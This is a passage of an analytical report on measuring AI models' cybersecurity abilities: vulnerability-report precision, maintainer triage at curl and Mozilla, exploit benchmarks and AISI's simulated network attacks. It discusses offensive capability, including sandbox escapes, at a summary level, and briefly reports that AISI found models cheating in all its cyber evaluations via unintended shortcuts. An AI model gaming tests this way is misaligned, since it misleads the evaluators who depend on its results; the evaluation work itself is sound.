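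Even 0.5% is a lenient limit on the false-alarm rate for a large codebase. With 100,000 functions, it allows about 500 false alarms, and a detector that raised that many while finding 9 of the 10 flaws would have a precision of under 2%. The metric is also hard to apply to current systems, because a language model that writes reports has no threshold to adjust and an agent reads only the code it chooses. More recent work has therefore counted the reports that systems make on whole projects.

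### Reports on 24 real projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* for five research tools built around language models, four conventional analysers (programs that apply fixed rules to code) and two general programming agents. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers first measured recall on 265 known flaws of eight types. Claude Code found 192, Codex found 165, and CodeQL, a widely used conventional analyser, found 37. When the researchers gave both agents the names of each project's own functions for allocating and freeing memory, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code.

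They then ran the tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including several sections of the Linux kernel. Nobody knew how many flaws this code contained, so the researchers could measure precision but not recall. Of the 6,442 reports they took, up to 300 per tool and project, 5,896 (92%) were false.

That average says little about any single tool, because a few tools produced most of the reports.

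| System | Reports judged | False | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44 | 9 | 80% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 103 | 21% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 268 | 211 | 21% |
| CodeQL | 829 | 704 | 15% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 1,912 | 1,870 | 2% |

IRIS, one of the research tools, uses a language model to specify for CodeQL which functions handle untrusted data, and then to review CodeQL's findings. A newer model made IRIS far more precise, but its recall on the known flaws did not improve.

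Codex judged which reports were false, including its own. This is a serious conflict, since a model that misreads code when writing a report may misread it the same way when judging that report. But people checked up to five accepted and five rejected reports for each tool on each project, and Codex made so few reports that this covered all 44. Across all tools, people agreed with 94% of the 621 verdicts they checked.

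The base-rate arithmetic applies to a system that gives a verdict on every function. Codex didn't do that, so it could reach 80% precision even though some of the projects have millions of lines. It ran about 32 searches and other commands for every flaw it reported, against Claude Code's 21, and averaged fewer than two reports per project. Its precision was high partly because it reported very little. How many flaws it left unreported in those 24 projects is unknown.

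In 63% of the false alarms, the tool flagged harmless code as a dangerous operation, and in another 15% it failed to follow the data through other functions. For example, Claude Code reported that a function in Linux could fail without releasing some memory, but the function's caller releases it.

Many false alarms also came from a single wrong assumption. On the multimedia project GPAC, CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings that the code might use a null pointer, and 4,827 of them concerned functions that never return null when used as intended. Running the same analysis again would repeat all 4,827 warnings, but one new rule about those functions could remove them.

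Two of the researchers also examined 355 reports by hand to work out why tools raise false alarms. This took more than 150 person-hours, or about 25 minutes per report. At that pace, reviewing the 1,009 reports in the example above would take about 430 hours, or 47 hours for every real flaw. Reviewing the 18 reports left by an ideal second filter would take less than eight hours. A reviewer who only had to accept or reject each report would probably work faster.

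The models cost little compared with the labor of reading their reports. Claude Code cost $1.77 per report and Codex cost $2.93. But Claude Code made nearly five reports for every real flaw, so finding one would take about two hours of reading at the researchers' pace. With Codex it would take about half an hour, which would make Codex cheaper to use despite its higher cost per report.

### Checking a report by running the program

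The best second filter doesn't share the model's misunderstandings. For memory errors, AddressSanitizer can serve as that filter. It adds checks to a program when a developer builds it. If the program then touches memory that it shouldn't, the checks stop the program and print a description of the error. The model writes an input that should trigger the suspected flaw, the harness runs the program on that input, and only a detected error counts as a success. The argument about negative lengths would fail this test because the repaired FreeBSD function would reject the input and carry on.

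In the example, this filter would remove nearly all of the 1,000 false reports, but it would also remove reports of any real flaw that the model couldn't trigger. If the model built working inputs for 6 of the 9 flaws, a reviewer would receive 6 correct reports, and the other 3 flaws would look like false alarms.

Carlini and colleagues used this method when they tested Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos, on the Firefox browser. They sent 112 reports to its developer, Mozilla, which confirmed every one as a real bug. They had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg either, which they searched with Mythos.

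But a confirmed bug is not always a vulnerability. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all its crashing inputs in bulk, even when Anthropic wasn't sure a crash mattered for security. The work produced 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. If each vulnerability came from a separate report, precision was 100% for bugs and about 20% for vulnerabilities.

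A crash is also weak evidence if the test sets up a situation that an attacker could never create. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a rule that guards against this. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and Mozilla asks models to look for ways out of it. The model may rewrite Firefox's code to imitate an attacker who already controls the sandbox, but the rewritten code must run only inside the sandbox. If the model could also change the privileged part of the browser, it could cause crashes that would not show a way out of the sandbox.

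Mozilla had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla attributes the later improvement both to better models and to a harness that builds and runs tests, so its experience doesn't show how much the tests alone contributed.

The memory check can't confirm logic flaws, in which a program does something its design should forbid without misusing memory. For example, Address Sanitizer reports no error when a login page admits people without a password. A test can show that the page lets someone in, but the tester must know who is supposed to get in to recognize this as a flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for logic flaws, which include bypassed logins and some weaknesses in encryption software.

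Deciding whether a report is valid can take a lot of judgement, as one of the flaws that Mozilla published shows. A hijacked sandbox could send any image to the privileged part of Firefox, which would decode it as wallpaper. This would help an attacker only if the image decoder also had a flaw, and nobody had shown that it did. Mozilla still treated the report as valid, because it doesn't want privileged code to process files from an untrusted source.

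### Triage at curl and in Project Glasswing

Developers who maintain open-source software have to read the reports that contain these errors. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. For years, the curl project paid rewards for vulnerability reports. In 2025, it began receiving large numbers of AI-written reports that sounded plausible but were wrong.

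According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg tried several ways to stop the false reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. At the end of January 2026, he ended the rewards. LWN's *Stenberg*, a news item on the decision, quotes him on the "serious mental toll" of handling the reports and the time it took to disprove them.

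The reports soon improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a share as high as before the flood of AI-written reports or slightly higher. More of the other reports also identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and the curl team still had to read six or seven for each vulnerability. He expected the load on maintainers to get worse.

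In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a report he received in May. Someone else had used Mythos to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for him, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

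According to the report's notes on method, confirmation meant rereading the source code. Rereading can catch a careless mistake but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of what curl guarantees its users. The report was more accurate about ordinary bugs, listing about twenty with hardly any false alarms.

The scan also came after other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Every repaired flaw lowers the base rate, so the same model will be less precise on a codebase that others have already cleaned up. If developers repaired 9 of the 10 flaws in the earlier example and ran the model again, they could expect about one correct report among 1,000 false ones.

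Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports much higher precision. In this programme, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos and also used it to scan open-source software itself. By 22 May 2026, by Anthropic's count, Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity across more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these flaws. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

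The difference from curl is probably not due to chance. If 90.6% of reports were valid in every project, three or more out of five would be false less than 1% of the time. The Glasswing figure covers only the flaws that Mythos rated most severe, and most of those projects have probably had less scrutiny than curl. The judges also differed. Stenberg's team knew what curl's documentation warned users about, and an outside firm might have accepted some of the findings it rejected. Anthropic's figure is good evidence that most of the reviewed findings were real, but it doesn't show how many the maintainers would accept as vulnerabilities.

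Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review, suggests that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. It points out that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that discoveries surged at the same time as spending. It counts four false positives in the curl report, one more than Stenberg did, apparently because it includes the ordinary bug. If Epoch AI is right, testing whether models can recognise a flaw in a single function would miss most of what Mythos added.

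Correct reports also take work to check and repair. While Anthropic's researchers were checking the first Firefox bug, Opus 4.6 found 50 more crashing inputs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. In the open-source part of Glasswing, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and the maintainers had repaired 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and these flaws took an average of two weeks to repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

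## From single steps to a completed attack

A confirmed vulnerability is only the start of an attack. To take over a company's network, an attacker has to turn flaws into working exploits, steal passwords and move from one computer to the next. An evaluator who tests these steps separately must combine the scores to predict whether a whole attack will succeed.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that an attack follows a fixed sequence of *n* steps and that the attacker must complete all of them. Write *p*₁ for the chance of completing the first step, *p*₂ for the chance of completing the next one after that, and so on. The chance of completing the attack is

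$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

This is exact if each rate is conditional, meaning that it describes only the runs that completed every earlier step. It becomes an approximation when an evaluator fills in scores from separate tests, or assumes the same rate *p* for every step, so that *P* = *pⁿ*. With 32 steps at 95% each,

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19.$$

For a 50% chance of finishing, each step would have to succeed about 97.9% of the time, because

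$$0.5^{1/32} \approx 0.979.$$

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Small differences between success rates near 100% matter a great deal over many steps, and they are hard to measure. A model that passes 98 of 100 trials could have a true success rate from about 93% to 99.8%, at 95% confidence. Over 32 steps, its chance of finishing would be about 10% at the low end of that range and more than 90% at the high end.

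### From a flaw to a working exploit

The shortest useful chain has two steps, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages, but Carlini and colleagues report that it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

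The exact number of attempts isn't reported, so the success rates are unknown, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. However, the target was easier to attack than the real browser because it imitated the process that handles web pages without the sandbox around it or some of Firefox's other defences. An attacker would need at least one more step to take over the computer.

In another experiment, Anthropic's models had to find flaws themselves and do as much damage as they could. Each model made one run on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused simple crashes, the two lowest levels, roughly 250 to 275 times and never reached the highest level, complete control of the program. Mythos caused 595 simple crashes, a little more than twice as many, and took complete control ten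 times.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides the work more finely. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed program and the repair, and a computer checks which of 16 capabilities its exploit achieves.

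All the models could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, which walls off the memory that web pages use. Mythos was the only model that could reliably get out of that sandbox, which it did for more than half of the flaws. It then ran code of its choice for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this in the same harness, although one did so for two flaws with a private harness.

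A test that only checked whether these models could trigger the flaw would have found almost no difference between them. Many evaluations of vulnerability discovery stop there because a crash is easy to check.

Mythos also found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which it combined two to four flaws to gain full control. Each flaw typically allowed only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory, which was of little use on its own.

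In its June 2026 review, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in exploitation, but that its advance in discovery was uncertain. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

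Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code on which the strongest models still had much room to improve, so it looked at publicly recorded flaws from 21 organisations that had used Mythos. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also offered companies up to $100 million in free use, and they might have found many of the same flaws with an older model if they had done that much extra searching.

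Skill at exploitation also helps with discovery, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos raises few false alarms. Trying to exploit a flaw can also correct a mistaken judgement of its severity. Anthropic's researchers say they might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw after reading the source code, because a standard protection should have blocked the attack. Only the attempt to exploit the flaw revealed that the protection didn't apply there.

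### Separate challenges and a simulated network

*Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of how much it helps a model to be given the steps. It used 40 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model received only the goal in the unguided version, and worked through a series of questions leading towards the solution in the guided version.

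Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the challenges unguided and 15.0% guided, while GPT-4o solved 12.5% unguided and 17.5% guided. The differences were only one and two challenges out of 40, so the guidance had no clear effect on whether the models finished. But Claude answered an average of 43.9% of the guiding questions correctly, almost three times the share of guided challenges it completed. Since then, according to Epoch AI, Mythos has essentially reached the top of the unguided scale.

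The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both separate challenges and simulated networks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, a level no model could handle before April 2025. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours.

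Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

By then, both models could complete nearly all of the separate challenges. The longest six would take an expert between 8 and 12 hours each. Mythos completed all six every time, and so did GPT-5.5 once AISI removed a token limit. Anyone who looked only at these six would have expected both models to complete the network attack almost every time.

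AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that model rankings can also change between separate challenges and a multi-step network attack, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on separate challenges at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and its average was closer to that of the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on separate challenges but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

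AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its results on separate challenges because it has many challenges but few simulated networks. It also can't tell from the step counts why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may have lacked the skill for one step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

### When the product is too high or too low

AISI's separate challenges are different tasks from the steps of a network attack, so multiplying the challenge scores together doesn't give a valid estimate of success on the whole attack. Even with a score for every step, the product could be too high or too low. The invented cases below all have 32 steps and a 95% average success rate when each step is tested separately.

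| How the steps behave in the attack | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- |
| Every step succeeds 95% of the time, independently | 19% |
| Thirty steps never fail, and two succeed 20% of the time | 4% |
| Half of all targets allow 100% at every step, the other half 90% | 52% |
| The attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same chance | 92% |
| A separate route of the same length also leads to the goal | 35% |
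| Earlier mistakes cut the rate to 90% for the last 16 steps | 8% |

When some steps are harder than others, using the average success rate for every step overestimates the chance of completing the attack, because the product of rates with a given average is largest when they are all equal. AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on an industrial control system and has only 7 steps. The newer version of Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs, half as often as it completed the 32-step attack, The Last Ones. If all the steps within each attack were equally hard, the success rate per step would be about 84% on Cooling Tower and 98% on The Last Ones.

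The number of steps depends on how the attack is divided. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps of The Last Ones as forming 9 milestones. Mythos's original success rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to 96% per step but only 87% per milestone, so neither figure means much unless the steps resemble the tasks in a separate test.

Getting stuck on a hard step also leaves a model untested on the later steps. The earlier version of Mythos got stuck among the ordinary office systems and never completed Cooling Tower, so its failure is not good evidence about how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

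Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps usually underestimates the chance of completing the whole attack, because failures are correlated. Each step's rate is an average over easy and difficult targets, but a real attack has one target throughout. A company that neglects its passwords probably neglects its updates too, so an attacker who gets through the first few steps has a better than average chance at the rest.

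If the step scores come from single attempts, their product is also too low because agents can recover from errors during the full attack. In AISI's simulations, an agent can keep trying until it has used 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still making progress at that limit. But agents can often retry during separate challenges too, so the step scores may already include some recovery.

The shared token budget has the opposite effect. A budget of 100 million tokens over 32 steps averages about 3 million per step, whereas AISI allowed up to 50 million for each expert challenge. An agent that uses many tokens on one step has fewer left for the others.

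Alternative routes can add many successes. Cheng and colleagues also describe ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws in which a model must exploit a particular flaw to retrieve a secret. Mythos retrieved the secret 226 times, 157 of them through the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 retrieved it 36 times, 15 of them through the intended flaw. A calculation based only on the intended route would have missed almost a third of Mythos's successes and more than half of Opus's.

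Some shortcuts exist only because of how the testers built the test. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check whether the method behind an unexpected success would also have worked on a real network.

Earlier mistakes can create situations that a separate test never includes, which makes the product too high. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading systems on simulated networks and found that they triggered honeypots, which are decoys meant to catch intruders, and left warning signs for defenders. On a guarded network, either mistake could lead someone to disconnect the computer the attacker was using. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could make such mistakes there and continue.

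### Constant failure rates

The product model can also use time in place of steps. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate on a task of length *t* would then be

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

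where *h* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks. Ord found that this fitted early data from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

The formula also makes a prediction that is easy to check. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about 32% of *h*, because

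$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

In late 2025, METR initially estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its failure rate were constant over the length of a task, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The estimates are uncertain, but the model apparently failed at many fairly short tasks and still completed many long ones, so length alone was a poor guide to which tasks it would fail.

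AISI's results depart from a constant failure rate in the other direction. If the newer Mythos had a constant hourly failure rate and completed a 20-hour attack 60% of the time, it would complete a 10-hour task about 77% of the time. But Mythos never failed any of the six longest challenges, even though AISI gave it far fewer tokens for each than for the network attack. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the network attack was probably harder than its length in human hours suggests.

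The step counts on The Last Ones allow another rough check. Suppose that a run ends at the first step the agent can't complete, and that every step has the same success rate. Mythos's original average of 22 steps would then imply a success rate of 97.6% per step and a completion rate of about 46%, but it finished only 30% of its runs. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a completion rate of about 22%, but it finished none of its ten runs. Chance could explain either shortfall, but one would expect both if some of the later steps are especially hard.

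Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed differences in difficulty by making models repeat one simple task. The model had a list of words and their numbers. At every turn, it received words from the list, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so any failure was a failure of execution.

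If accuracy per step stays at *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

An improvement from 99% to 99.5% doubles this number from about 69 to 138. This explains the paper's title, since a gain that looks trivial on a short test can double the length of task a model can manage.

But accuracy fell as the task went on, even in models that did the first steps perfectly. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. Most agents in 2026 reason this way, so this effect may now be small. Even so, it is a clear case where testing each step separately, with an error-free record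 every time, would overestimate performance on the whole task.

### Whole attacks by newer models

In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on single tasks and on complete attacks. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
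| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Complete multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

The success rate on complete attacks more than doubled, while scores on separate tasks rose by at most 15 points. The product model predicts roughly this pattern when task scores are already high, because removing the last few failures makes a large difference over many steps.

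Multiplying Astra's perfect scores gives a predicted success rate of 100%, but Astra failed about two-fifths of the complete attacks. Part of the explanation may be that there were only 22 separate tasks. A perfect record over 50 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and a chain of 20 steps that each succeed 94% of the time would succeed only 29% of the time. Astra's weak score for evading detection could also matter in any scenario that requires evasion.

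Astra completed 9 of the 10 attack scenarios at least once, so most of its failures were on attacks it completed in other runs. *AgentCyberRange* also found that results varied between runs.

Models can also find chains of weaknesses in real systems. AISI used several models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform, and one found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. This cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

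On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no planted route to the goal. The models therefore had to find their own route, and the designers had no list of steps whose success rates they could multiply.

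Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although in Irregular's separate tests it had been only 6 and 15 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the two types of task most relevant here.

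Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

The attack was shorter than AISI had intended, however. The models were supposed to break into computers on the edge of the network before reaching the internal systems. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach those systems directly, though they still had no passwords. The results therefore don't show how often the models would have completed the intended attack from outside.

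The network also had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. Both of OpenAI's models in Irregular's test had evaded detection only about half the time, so such a team could have made a large difference. According to Mathur, AISI plans to fix the network's isolation and test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

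## What whole-repository benchmarks still leave out

Many newer benchmarks avoid some limits of single-function tests by giving the model a complete code repository. But they can still leave out part of the task, because the testers can tell the model which function to judge, as in JITVul, or describe the flaw it should find.

Four benchmarks show how much the supplied information varies. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can trace how an attack passes through a program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce inputs that trigger known flaws. CWE-Bench-Java contains 120 known flaws in Java projects. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can produce inputs that reach a chosen point in a program.

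| Benchmark | Supplied besides the code | What the system must produce | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulnGym, main task | The title and description of the flaw | Where the attack enters, where it does harm, and the path between | Both ends must be within five lines of the reference locations |
| CyberGym, main task | A short description of the flaw and a program to run | An input that triggers the flaw | The input must crash the flawed version but not the repaired one |
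| CWE-Bench-Java | A project that compiles | A report of the known flaw | Comparison with the developers' repair |
| SWE-Test, fixed targets | A point in the code to reach | An input that reaches it | Running the program on the input |

CWE-Bench-Java supplies the least, but researchers often test tools on it that have a narrow scope. According to *Less Is More* (2026), CodeQL detected 27 of the flaws, and IRIS, which builds on CodeQL, detected 55 (46%). IRIS handles only certain types of weakness. When IRIS supported 11 types, *QLCoder* (2025) could use it on just 24 of 65 newer flaws. If IRIS also found 46% of those 24, it would find about 17% of the 65.

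### VulnGym's full task and subtasks

VulnGym contains 184 advisories, which are public notices of flaws, from 23 popular open-source repositories. For each one, Ji and colleagues marked the entry point, where an attacker's input comes in, the critical operation, where it does harm, and the path between them. An attack can have more than one route, so the 184 advisories produced 408 such entries. In Open WebUI, a web interface for chatbots, text from a saved prompt passed through several components before a web page inserted it unsafely.

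Ji and colleagues set an end-to-end task, in which the agent has to find the entry point, the critical operation and the path. They also set three subtasks, in which the agent has to find the entry point given the correct critical operation, the critical operation given the entry point, or the path given both.

Three models were each tested in three harnesses on the 31 advisories with the longest paths. The best of the nine combinations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenHands harness, found a correct entry for 7 of them (about 23%). With so few advisories, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 40%.

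The agents did worst when they lacked the entry point. Given the correct critical operation, they located an average of 8.5% of the entry points, and the best combination located 18.6%. Given the entry point, they located an average of 18.1% of the critical operations, and the best located 30.2%. The same pattern appeared on the full task, where 80 of the 347 failures that Ji and colleagues classified had the right critical operation but the wrong entry point, and only 32 had the reverse. A likely reason is that a critical operation often looks suspicious by itself, while an entry point matters only because of where its data ends up.

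Even when given the start and end points, the agents rarely reconstructed the steps between them well. On average they found 44% of those steps, and only a fifth of the steps they listed were correct.

Overall, the agents also did slightly worse on one subtask than on the full task, which is puzzling because the subtask requires only half the answer. In the full task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands located both the entry point and the critical operation for 7 of 46 entries. When it already had the correct critical operation and needed only the entry point, it succeeded in 1 of 43 cases. Across all nine combinations, the agents found both 9.7% of the time in the full task, slightly more often than they found the entry point alone in the subtask.

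The advisory text probably explains this. Agents in the full task receive the advisory's title and description, whereas Ji and colleagues mention supplying only code locations in the subtasks. The title of the Open WebUI advisory gives the type of flaw, the feature that contains it and the setting that must be switched on. If the subtasks left this text out, a few sentences of description helped agents about as much as the exact line where the harm happens. The subtasks would then show which piece is hardest to find, but not how much each piece contributes to the full task's difficulty.

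VulnGym's end-to-end task is easier than real work in one respect, because it starts after somebody has discovered and described the flaw. It is harder in another, because the agents could only list, search and read files. They couldn't run the program to test a guess, which Mythos did in Anthropic's search. The grading is also strict. In 103 of the classified failures, the agent reached at least one correct file but neither correct line. Ji and colleagues didn't test any leading closed models, so 22.58% doesn't estimate what the strongest systems can do.

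### Reproduction in CyberGym

CyberGym is older and better known, and several AI developers report scores on it when they release a model. Its 1,507 software flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks).

In the main task, the agent receives the flawed code and a description with a median length of 24 words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write these descriptions from the developers' notes on each repair. They dropped flaws whose notes lacked enough information, such as the approximate location and cause. In one task, the description names the function that reads one type of image file and explains that one block of the file must be shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function's name, built an image file with a short block, and crashed the program on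 its second attempt.

In this task, the agent reproduces a known flaw from a description. This takes skill, because the agent has to work out how an input travels through a large program, and it is useful to attackers and defenders who have read a public report. But the description lets the agent skip most of the search it would need to find an unknown flaw.

When Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without descriptions, its success rate fell from about 9.4% to 3.5%. This comparison slightly overstates the effect on discovery, because an agent with no description may find a different flaw and get no credit for it.

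The best result in the original study was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning the leading models were close to the highest achievable score. A model at that level can turn nearly any short description of a flaw into a crash, but its score doesn't show how often it would find the flaw without the description.

Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real ability. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them descriptions of any flaws, and confirmed 7 new flaws found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. GPT-5 also did better at reproducing known flaws. This is some evidence that reproduction scores rank models correctly for discovery, but it comes from only two models. We also can't tell what share of the flaws each model found, because nobody knows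 how many the 431 projects contained.

The wording of other benchmarks can hide the same difference. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) claims to measure how well models "hunt real vulnerabilities", but its agents work from disclosed reports, with specific instructions for triggering each flaw. The best system solved 58% of the tasks.

### Flaws missing from the answer key

Removing the description makes grading harder, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real codebase. So testers measure recall against the flaws they know about.

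Suppose a codebase has 50 flaws, 10 of which are on the list. System A finds 8 of the listed flaws and nothing else. System B finds 4 of the listed flaws and 16 others.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on the list | 80% | 40% |
| True recall | 16% | 40% |
| Precision if unlisted finds count as false | 100% | 20% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

A scores far higher than B on the list, although B found more than twice as many flaws. B would look even worse if a tester treated its 16 new finds as false alarms.

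*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a codebase and the tools to build it, but no description of a flaw, and asked them to find a flaw, use it to crash the program, and repair the flaw. The 920 tasks come from 139 projects, and each has one listed flaw. An agent succeeded if its own input crashed the program, its repair stopped that crash, and the program still passed its tests. The researchers then checked how often the repair also fixed the listed flaw.

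| System | Any flaw found and repaired | Listed flaw repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, $10 limit | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, $10 limit | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 limit | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |

About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes left the listed flaw in place. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.4 leads Gemini by less than 2 points instead of 22, and it falls behind Opus 4.6 without a spending limit.

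Giving credit for any flaw also lets an agent settle for the easiest one in the program. Many of the tasks use different versions of the same project, so an agent might get credit for the same easy flaw several times. A few of the repairs also only added a check where the program crashed, without fixing the cause.

The same systems repaired 83% to 87% of the listed flaws when they received an input that triggered the crash and a log of what happened, so finding the flaws was harder for them than repairing them.

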